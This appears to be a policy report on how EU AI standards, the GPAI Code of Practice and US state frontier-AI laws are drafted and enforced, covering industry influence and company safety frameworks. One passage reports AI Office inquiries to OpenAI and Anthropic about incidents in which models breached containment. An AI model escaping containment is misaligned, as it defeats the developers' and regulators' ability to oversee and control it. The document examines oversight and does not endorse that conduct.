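CEN and CENELEC publish no list of the experts on JTC 21, so Corporate Europe Observatory made its own. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variants of "JTC21". They added people whom others' posts clearly described as members, and a few more from sources such as conference biographies. They found 143 people and sorted them by employer:

| Group | People | Share |
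|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

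A task group inside JTC 21 sent its members a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants".

Neither count is reliable enough to settle the question. Corporate Europe Observatory relied on what people say about themselves online and could not confirm everyone's membership. A consultant looking for clients has more reason to advertise a committee seat than a civil servant does, though the group says there is no reason to assume a bias between individuals. The list is also incomplete, because the Commission knew of more than 200 registered experts and the researchers missed at least 57 of them. If there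 were exactly 200, the corporate share could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the missing 57 came from a company or consultancy, to 68%, if all of them did.

The questionnaire came from inside the committee and could in principle have reached every member. But the results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission's account of them gives no response rate. If only half the members answered, the other half's answers could have reversed the result. The Commission says it holds no official statistics on the membership.

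The two counts may differ only in how they classify consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with the corporations because clients may be paying for their time, but a consultant who filled in the questionnaire might well have ticked "independent". Moving the 24 consultants out of the corporate group would leave 62% of the members outside it by Corporate Europe Observatory's own figures, which matches the questionnaire. Nobody outside the committee can tell whether the consultants answered this way, because they don't have to declare publicly whom they represent.

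The confidentiality rules make all of this harder to check, though they are a little narrower than Corporate Europe Observatory suggests. The group quotes the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal who else took part. The Commission quotes a longer version, which applies to the use of information that isn't in the official minutes and allows disclosure with consent. Even so, one participant from a non-profit felt unable to tell the researchers who was on the committee.

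Membership of the national committees is probably more important, since these committees decide how their countries vote. A few national standards bodies publish the names, so the figures for their committees are more reliable than either count of JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies held more than half of the seats in France, where civil society had 4%. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. In Britain, which still belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two of the 89 members came from civil society.

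### How numbers and prepared texts shape a consensus

A headcount includes everyone who could speak, but a few active people usually do most of the work. An officer of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there keep track of the drafts and at most five write anything. The October 2025 plan to have small groups of already active experts finish the delayed texts was a sensible way to save time, but it favoured those who already had the resources to be active.

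Working groups in JTC 21 decide by consensus, which in standards bodies means general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest. Each group's convenor judges whether there is consensus. Agreement appears stronger when more people, from more countries, support a proposal.

Multinationals have an advantage in European standards committees because a company with offices in several EU countries can join the standards body in each, and each body can nominate experts. One anonymous participant described seeing people from seven countries raise their hands and make much the same point, before realising that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also recalled employees of one company defending each other's comments from different national delegations. When the EU planned to give national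 bodies a larger role, ECIPE (2023), a trade-policy think tank in Brussels, warned that one European discussion would become 30 national debates, and that only large companies could afford to take part in many of them.

Submitting a prepared text can matter as much as voting. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, says drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on bias testing, for example, can submit it the same week. The group then discusses how often to run the company's tests and how to word the results. Anyone who prefers an outside audit has to write a proposal from scratch and persuade the group to start again. The company also saves money if the final standard resembles its policy, because it has less to change.

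This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited to interviews with a little over ten people, several of them anonymous and some with an interest in the outcome. The interviewees describe how pressure works but don't identify a clause in a finished AI standard that resulted from it. The best-documented attempt to apply such pressure, in the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, failed.

Some of the committee's offices also went to people from outside the large companies. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. That group produced EN 18286, and the consumer body ANEC contributed from the beginning. Both bodies can speak and draft but cannot vote. Microsoft employees, meanwhile, regularly headed at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation must present the position their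 national committee has agreed, which limits their power. But they help form that position, and one expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that "the real influence is in how you say things".

### The Commission's defence

The Commission defends industry's role mainly on the grounds that JTC 21 needs industry's expertise to turn a duty such as "appropriate accuracy" into a verifiable requirement. A standard that companies can't apply also wouldn't protect anyone.

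The Commission's other answer is that it reviews the finished standards. This review can lead to rejection, as it did for ISO/IEC 42001. It works better against a standard that contradicts the Act than against one that chooses the weaker of two permissible options, because the Commission doesn't claim the power to overrule technical choices. The Commission also had a strong reason to accept the standards it received, since they were late and companies were waiting for them.

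The Commission tries to correct the imbalance with money as well. EU law recognises four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers in standard-setting. The average annual grants are:

| Organisation | Represents | EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
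| ECOS | Environmental interests | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

These sums cover standards of every kind, from toys to machinery, and AI is a small part of the work. ETUC's grant would pay for a handful of staff. A Commission evaluation found that EU funding mostly offsets the costs these organisations face, but that long procedures and the expense of taking part still hold them back. Separate EU grants pay for experts from universities, small firms and other civil society groups. Some obstacles aren't financial. One non-profit expert waited nine months for access to the committee's documents.

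Civil society groups do take part in JTC 21's work. ETUC reported that the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen drew around 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, including people from ANEC, ETUC, Small Business Standards and several non-profits. The Commission says that experts from such groups are clearly more numerous here than in the standards work for other product safety laws. Those earlier numbers were easy to exceed, since human rights groups had little reason to attend meetings about matters such as the flammability of toys.

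### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public. It also asked for a better balance of interests and proposed rules modelled on those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on new laws.

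The Commission replied that those rules would not work because members of an expert group must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a good objection to the conflict-of-interest rule, but it doesn't apply to disclosure, because an engineer can name her employer and keep her seat. The Commission's arguments against disclosure were that it held no record of the affiliations, that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies with their own rules, and that someone would first have to assess the effect on their business model. In its letter of January 2025 it had also cited data protection and copyright, and suggested that anyone interested could apply to join through their national body.

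Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary of her decision, she was satisfied that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews their standards before approving them. She also noted its work to involve more of civil society. But she stressed that transparency matters in any procedure for designing measures that will play a key role in carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions.

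Two days later, the European Ombudsman's office announced the outcome under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The headline is accurate, but it emphasizes her request to the Commission over the finding that cleared it. That finding covers only the Commission's conduct, not whether companies dominate JTC 21.

The suggestions don't bind the Commission, and the Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. The Commission has some leverage over them because it helps fund them and sets the terms of each request. Under the AI request, they must already report on how they involve different interests. In a future request, the Commission could also ask them to publish the names of the experts' employers.

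## The EU Code of Practice and its appointed drafters

Thirteen experts wrote the Code of Practice in a little over nine months. Their names are public, unlike those of most experts on JTC 21.

Codes of practice entered the Act late in the negotiations. Neither the Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had proposed them. They seem to have grown out of a paper that the French, German and Italian governments circulated in November 2023. The three governments opposed untested legal rules for these models and suggested compulsory self-regulation through codes of conduct. There is no public record of the final negotiating rounds, so outsiders can't trace how that suggestion became Article 56 of the Act.

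### Who held the pen

Article 56 tells the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, but it doesn't settle who should write them. The AI Office chose to appoint chairs and vice-chairs, 13 in all according to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a paper from a Berlin think tank. Four of them led the working group on transparency and copyright, whose rules apply to general-purpose models of every size. The other nine led three groups on safety and security, whose rules apply only to models with systemic risk. These were their affiliations when the AI Office appointed them in September 2024:

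| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and assessing risks | Matthias Samwald, Medical University of Vienna | Marta Ziosi, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative; Alexander Zacherl, independent systems designer |
| Technical measures against risks | Yoshua Bengio, Université de Montréal and Mila | Daniel Privitera, KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank; Nitarshan Rajkumar, University of Cambridge |
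| Risk management inside companies | Marietje Schaake, Stanford University | Markus Anderljung, Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI); Anka Reuel, Stanford University |

Six of the nine worked at universities and none at a frontier developer. In a joint statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. Bengio had already shaped the International AI Safety Report, and Anderljung the 2023 paper on frontier AI.

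MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* objects that not all the chairs and vice-chairs were EU citizens or belonged to EU institutions. Six of the nine safety drafters worked in Britain or North America, but a foreign employer is weak evidence of foreign influence. Schaake, for example, is a Dutch former member of the European Parliament.

The chairs drafted the Code for the AI Office, which had appointed them, supported them with its staff, and would later judge the result. The second draft also included a box in which the AI Office suggested that some of the text on the meaning of "systemic risk" might belong in its own guidelines instead.

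### Who could comment and who could speak

The AI Office ran a public consultation alongside its call for participants and received 427 responses. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, twelve days after the consultation closed. The drafts followed quickly:

| Text | Published | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages of measures and sub-measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages, now with commitments and performance indicators |
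| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Four documents with 18 commitments |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters with 12 commitments |

Each working group had about 300 members, according to MediaLaws, so some people must have joined more than one. Members could attend online meetings and answer polls, submit questions on a form, and comment on each draft in a questionnaire. They could also ask to speak, but the organisers selected only ten speakers in advance for each meeting.

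The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) records that the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft. The chairs decided for themselves what to do with them, and none of the submitters wrote any of the text.

The chairs also met developers in separate workshops, starting before the first draft. The Commission promised to share the minutes of these workshops with all participants. The chairs discussed the drafts with national officials through the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, and spoke to a working group of the European Parliament in December 2024. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists "industry best practice" among the drafters' sources, along with research on AI governance and the experience of providers and working-group members.

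The timetable favoured organisations with staff to spare, such as companies with policy teams, over lone academics who had to fit the work around teaching. Participants had until 15 January 2025 to comment on the second draft, less than four weeks that included the Christmas holidays. They had 19 days to comment on the third.

Participants in drafting the Code had less power than experts in JTC 21, who can propose wording and hold out against a consensus. The Code's chairs didn't need a consensus, which made the process fast and meant that a company gained little by having seven employees make the same point. But Article 56 didn't require the chairs to explain why they had rejected a comment, and participants had no vote.

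### The performance indicators that disappeared

Under Article 56, a code should contain commitments or measures, "including key performance indicators as appropriate". A performance indicator is something an outsider can count or check, such as the share of serious incidents that a company reported on time. The second draft included preliminary examples of such indicators, but the final Code has none.

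The public record explains only part of this change. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes a "more streamlined structure" and attributes the improvements to feedback on the second draft. So the chairs simplified the text at least partly because participants had asked them to.

When the Commission assessed the finished Code in August 2025, it accepted the lack of indicators because companies were at an early stage of applying the Code and had very different capacities, according to MediaLaws. The Commission encouraged companies to consider developing indicators later. This explains the Commission's approval, but it isn't evidence of why the chairs removed the indicators.

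Finding out who asked for the change would require the written comments on the second draft and the minutes of the developers' workshops. Companies had an obvious motive to ask for it, since an indicator makes it easier to show that a company has broken a commitment. But the chairs could have made the same decision without any pressure, because nobody had much experience with these commitments and a badly chosen indicator can lead a company to improve the number without reducing the risk.

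The drafters also revised the list of risks that companies must assess, and the number of commitments fell from 18 to 12 between the third draft and the final text. The chairs could merge two commitments and keep the substance of both, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the Code became weaker.

### How a voluntary text binds

Article 55 of the AI Act sets extra duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that they fulfil these duties. The Act requires a provider that follows neither a code nor a standard to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", as quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide published by METR for staff at AI companies.

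Following the Code is evidence that a company complies, but the AI Office can still examine the case and conclude that it doesn't. Only harmonised standards bring a presumption of compliance, so MediaLaws overstates the effect of signing when it says that signatories enjoy one.

The Commission gave the Code official status on 1 August 2025, the day before the rules on general-purpose models began to apply, by issuing an opinion that the Code adequately covers the duties in Article 55 and the documentation and copyright duties in Article 53. The AI Board has also endorsed the Code as adequate.

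The Commission's stronger option under Article 56 is to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that puts a law into effect, and so give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Act doesn't specify what this would change. On one reading, the Code would become the only accepted way to show compliance, even for companies that had never signed it. Article 56 would also have let the Commission write common rules itself if the process had failed, which gave companies that disliked the Code a reason to help finish it.

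In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission also promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. It has said it will focus on whether they keep their commitments, and it may count those commitments in a company's favour when setting a fine.

Under paragraph 95 of the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which Kodama and Chen quote, companies that have not signed the Code "are expected to explain" how their measures ensure compliance with the Act. They can do this with a gap analysis that compares their measures with those in the Code. According to the guidelines, these companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply.

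### A company that signs and one that doesn't

The Commission's list has 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta isn't on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) dates Meta's refusal to sign the Code to February 2025, five months before the text was final. Meta confirmed its refusal in July. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

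Both Anthropic and Meta have to obey Article 55, and they face the same maximum fines. The difference lies in how each shows that it complies:

| Question | Anthropic, a signatory | Meta, a non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| What does it follow? | The Code's Safety and Security chapter | Its own measures, which must satisfy Article 55 |
| What must it explain? | How it carries out its commitments | Why its measures are adequate, for instance in a gap analysis |
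| Who tests a new model? | Its own staff and independent outside evaluators, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" | The Act requires an evaluation but doesn't require outsiders |
| When must it report a theft of model weights? | Within five days | "Without undue delay", in the Act's words |
| What can it expect from the AI Office? | Checks on whether it keeps its commitments | More requests for information and for access to its models |

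If each company discovered that thieves had copied one of its models, Anthropic would have five days to send a first report. Meta would have no fixed deadline and might take eight days, arguing that its investigators needed the time. The AI Office would know that the signatories had promised to report within five, and Meta would have to explain why it needed longer.

A gap analysis would compare all of Meta's measures with the Code in the same way, at once. For instance, the Code recommends that evaluators get at least twenty working days with a model before its release. If Meta gave its own testers ten, that would count as a gap, and Meta would have to argue that ten were enough. It might well succeed, for example if it had started testing earlier versions of the model months before.

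Meta therefore has to cite the Code too, since it must explain where it departs from it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* likewise describes the Code as informing the Commission's assessment of non-signatories' practices. GovAI employed Anderljung when he became a vice-chair, so it isn't a neutral source on the Code's influence, but the guidelines support its description.

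The guidelines aren't law, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. If Meta declined to do a gap analysis and offered other proof, the AI Office would have to judge that proof against Article 55. The Act refers to an "approved" code, while the guidelines refer to one "assessed as adequate". A company in a dispute with the Commission could try to argue that these terms mean different things.

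GovAI points out that providers who sign the Code still have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and that their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much that the results are hard to compare. The AI Office may therefore be unable to compare two companies' results even when both follow the Code.

### Did US companies get privileged access?

On 30 June 2025, ten days before the final text appeared, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the Code. Nemitz had recently retired from the Commission, where he had been a director and principal adviser. Oueslati works on European AI policy at The Future Society, a non-profit.

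In their view, some in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by the number of large companies that signed it, so a company could threaten not to sign unless the text was weakened. They cite Meta's early refusal as an example of how little a decision to sign might depend on what the Code required.

Their article is an opinion piece and gives little evidence for the access. It doesn't name the companies that saw the text, date the meetings or identify a clause that changed afterwards. Andrews provides some support in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which describes a letter in which lawmakers complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while the Parliament had not been consulted. However, the lawmakers were repeating what they had heard, and "most providers" is a wider group than a few American companies.

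The timetable at least allowed time for private access, since four months passed between the third draft and the final text without the Commission publishing a new draft. MediaLaws reports that drafting paused after criticism of the third draft and that consultations with providers followed.

MediaLaws also claims that the organisers never invited other participants to workshops of their own. This may be an overstatement, because in March 2025 the chairs announced plans for additional workshops with civil society and with companies that build products on general-purpose models. Participants in general could also still comment on the third draft.

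Defenders of the consultations can point to Article 56 of the Act, which lets the AI Office invite providers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Lawmakers thus gave the companies that have to comply a larger role from the start. There are also practical reasons for this, since only a developer knows whether it can give an outside evaluator twenty working days with an unreleased model, and a voluntary code is of little use if nobody signs it.

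This is a good argument for consulting companies, even at length, but it doesn't justify showing them a text that others couldn't see. The chairs could have sent the same draft to every participant on the same day. Article 56 also says codes should take due account of everyone's interests, including those of the people AI affects, and people can't object to a clause they haven't read. If the reports are accurate, the late access was unfair.

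It is harder to say whether it changed the Code. Outsiders can't connect a particular concession to a particular meeting without the draft that the companies saw and their comments on it. The final text kept the controversial requirement for independent external evaluation, though with an exception for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. Andrews also reports a complaint from an industry association, so the companies' side wasn't entirely satisfied.

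### Enforcement since August 2026

For a year after the duties took effect, the AI Office couldn't enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. In serious cases the AI Office can restrict a model's availability in the EU.

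It has modest capacity to use these powers. Days before enforcement began, the evaluation unit had 36 staff members, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A unit of that size can't examine every frontier model in depth, so it relies heavily on what companies tell it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq describes two sets. One concerned safety and security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

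The safety questions appear to follow the Code. Article 55 mentions neither outside evaluators nor monitoring after release, and the Code covers both. If Meta or another non-signatory was among the recipients, it had to answer questions about practices it had never agreed to adopt. The Commission can fine a company that withholds information or gives misleading answers.

In the autumn, the AI Office sent two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, requests about recent loss-of-control incidents. It asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* credits a new group of outside experts with contributing some of the questions.

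### Who interprets the Code now

The Commission appointed that group, the 60-member Scientific Panel, in June 2026. Members serve for two years in a personal capacity. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*, they advise the AI Office and national authorities on matters such as systemic risks, evaluation methods and which models to classify as posing a systemic risk. The panel can also alert the AI Office to new dangers. A separate Advisory Forum, with members from industry, academia and civil society, advises on the Act more widely, including on standards.

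At its meeting on 23 November, the panel discussed its first work on evaluations and on four areas of risk: cyberattacks, manipulation and socio-technical risks, chemical and biological weapons and similar threats, and loss of control. These closely match the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess. The panel's members didn't write the Code, but they already seem to organise their work by its categories.

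Companies that signed the Code belong to the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which discusses how to apply the Code consistently. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how it interprets several provisions, as the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports. The office said that data on how people use a model can form part of the monitoring that Measure 3.5 requires and can inform the company's risk assessment.

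The AI Office also told the Taskforce that companies may use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances, and only with strict evidence and procedures. Such a clause lets a company judge its model by how much danger the model adds to what is already available, so a rival's careless release could become a reason to relax safeguards. The AI Office published its report on the meeting on 3 August, so non-signatories such as Meta can read it, but only signatories could argue the point at the meeting.

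Some of the Code's terms need interpretation. For example, signatories must use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". The AI Office held a workshop on the qualifications and degree of independence such evaluators need, and published the results in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The most detailed interpretation so far concerns Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, focuses on Measure 8.1, which requires companies to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a large company, a board committee might oversee the risk, the head of a product might own it, a chief risk officer might support and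 monitor the work, and internal auditors might check that the arrangement works.

The report interprets the measure as a lawyer would, from its ordinary meaning, the surrounding law and its purpose. It then draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the result into priorities and a detailed checklist. It covers the measures on resources and on a healthy risk culture more briefly.

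The checklist isn't binding, but a compliance officer who has to satisfy the AI Office will probably start with it. Whoever wrote it may therefore influence how AI companies divide up responsibility for their most serious risks. The official catalogue lists DG CONNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office, as the author. It names no individual and doesn't indicate whether outside researchers did the work. By contrast, anyone can look up where the Code's drafters worked when they wrote it.

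## Company safety frameworks and the US state laws that enforce them

Safety frameworks began as voluntary company policies. The Code of Practice now requires every signatory to write one, and laws in California, New York and Illinois require one from every large developer of frontier models.

### From company policy to statute

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If a model reached a level before Anthropic had the matching safeguards, the company would have to pause. People in the field call this an if-then commitment. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

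Governments took up the idea that same month. At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea had arranged. Each company agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies chose their own thresholds, and no authority could punish a company for missing the deadline, though one that missed it would be expected to explain why.

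Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) appeared. In late 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members wrote the earliest frameworks, described what such frameworks had in common, as METR had done a few months before.

California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill on frontier models, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He sought advice from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group's final report in June 2025 favoured an approach that became known as "trust but verify", in which companies would disclose more about their safety practices and outsiders would check them. The report argued that "transparency and independent risk assessment are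 essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare" (quoted in MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, was by then sponsoring a milder successor, SB 53. His office changed the bill to "more closely align" with the experts' report, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. The law adopted the report's ideas on disclosure but didn't require audits.

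SB 53 takes its central requirement from existing industry practice. Its findings credit the major developers with having "voluntarily established" frameworks as "an industry best practice", but add that not all of them report consistently or fully enough. The law requires this type of document and much of its usual structure, but it names no company's document, so no single framework gained legal force.

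### What SB 53 requires

The law's main duties fall on developers that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The first subject is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

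The law thus requires a company to describe its approach to standards, but not to adopt any particular one. It also doesn't specify who decides when an industry has reached a consensus. A company could probably comply by writing that it reviews ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's guidance every year and adopts whatever suits frontier models. Some summaries make the duty sound firmer. The office of the Governor of California (2025) wrote that a framework must describe how the company "has incorporated" standards, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* refers to documentation of a developer's "alignment" with them.

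A standard can still gain legal force if a company writes it into its framework. Suppose a developer promises to protect its model weights according to a security standard that was previously optional. The developer now has to follow that standard, because SB 53 requires it to comply with its own framework. If it doesn't, California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promised only to "draw on" the same standard would be much harder to sue.

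The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, even for the smallest company that has to publish a framework. The total could be higher if a court counted many violations, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as one. For instance, if a company skips a promised test on three models, the law doesn't specify whether that is one violation or three.

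SB 53 also sets requirements that don't depend on what a company has promised. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They must also publish a report with each new model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

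### How New York adopted California's model

New York's RAISE Act, as introduced in 2025, had a different design. It required developers to have a "safety and security protocol" with reasonable protections, and banned them from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol had to be specific enough for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it, according to the New York State Senate's copy of the bill. A court could therefore have judged a developer's conduct against a standard of reasonableness it hadn't written.

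The legislature passed a revised version in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She reportedly threatened either to replace the whole text with California's law or to veto it. Under a compromise, she signed the bill in December 2025, and the legislature then passed amendments that replaced much of the text with provisions modelled on SB 53. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

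| Provision | RAISE Act as introduced | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company document | Safety and security protocol | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
| Ban on deploying unreasonably risky models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of the cost of training computation | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

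The bill texts show that legislators dropped the RAISE Act's audit requirement before Hochul's amendments, though accounts of the act can give the impression that she removed it because she weakened so much else. In the original version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the definition of permitted redactions covers a safety protocol "or audit report". In the version passed in June 2025, it mentions only the protocol. MultiState also places the removal in an amendment that preceded the governor's changes. The texts don't identify who asked for the removal, so her office or the companies may still have influenced it.

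New York's final RAISE Act repeats California's phrase about standards and best practices almost word for word, along with its finding that frameworks are an industry best practice. But it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's law requires a description of how it "approaches" each one. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, including on what companies must report or publish. The state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

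Illinois followed with SB 315. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties and votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
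| Maximum penalty for breaking one's own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws are similar enough to form a "de facto national compliance standard", because frontier developers operate in all three states. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) emphasizes the differences more and calls New York's law "another unique state standard". That description fits incident reporting, where deadlines range from three to fifteen days, but a company can write a single framework for all three states because each law lists the same ten subjects.

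### The company as author and subject of the rules

All three laws hold a company to a document it wrote itself. They also refer it to "industry-consensus best practices", and other companies' frameworks are some of the best evidence of what those practices are. The process is therefore partly circular. Companies write down what they do, the legislature treats this as good practice, and the attorney general checks whether each company keeps its own promises.

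The reference to national and international standards is one limit on companies' control over their own oversight, although company employees also help write those standards. The transparency report is another, because outsiders can compare the reported results with the company's promises.

One good reason to design a law this way is that nobody yet knows how best to test for many of these risks, so a legislature might prescribe a bad test. Under SB 53, companies can try different methods, and everyone else can see what they chose. Once one company publicly promises a safeguard, its rivals find it harder to argue that the safeguard is impractical. A company can also update its tests faster than a legislature can amend a law.

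The legal duty also gives developers more reason to keep their promises. Before 2026, a developer that abandoned its framework under commercial pressure risked only embarrassment. It now risks a lawsuit in California, and its employees have legal protection if they report a violation. Even a modest penalty could matter, since a company publicly found to have broken its safety promises might lose customers or staff.

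But the same duty gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to test every three months whether its models can help people make biological weapons, and another promises to test "as appropriate". If both go five months without a test, California can penalise only the first. The first company's lawyers will probably suggest softer wording for the next edition. The law requires a framework to cover thresholds and safeguards but doesn't set a minimum for either.

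*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes the related argument that agencies should be able to start a formal standard-setting process and hold companies to the resulting standards, including minimum safety measures. The standards could draw on the best company commitments, but a public body would decide which industry practices become compulsory. SB 53 requires annual recommendations on updating its definitions, but only the legislature can act on them. A bill in Congress would let a federal official set minimum requirements for frameworks.

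### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria to test how much each commits its company to do. The criteria adapt risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers published all 780 scores, each with supporting quotations and their reasoning.

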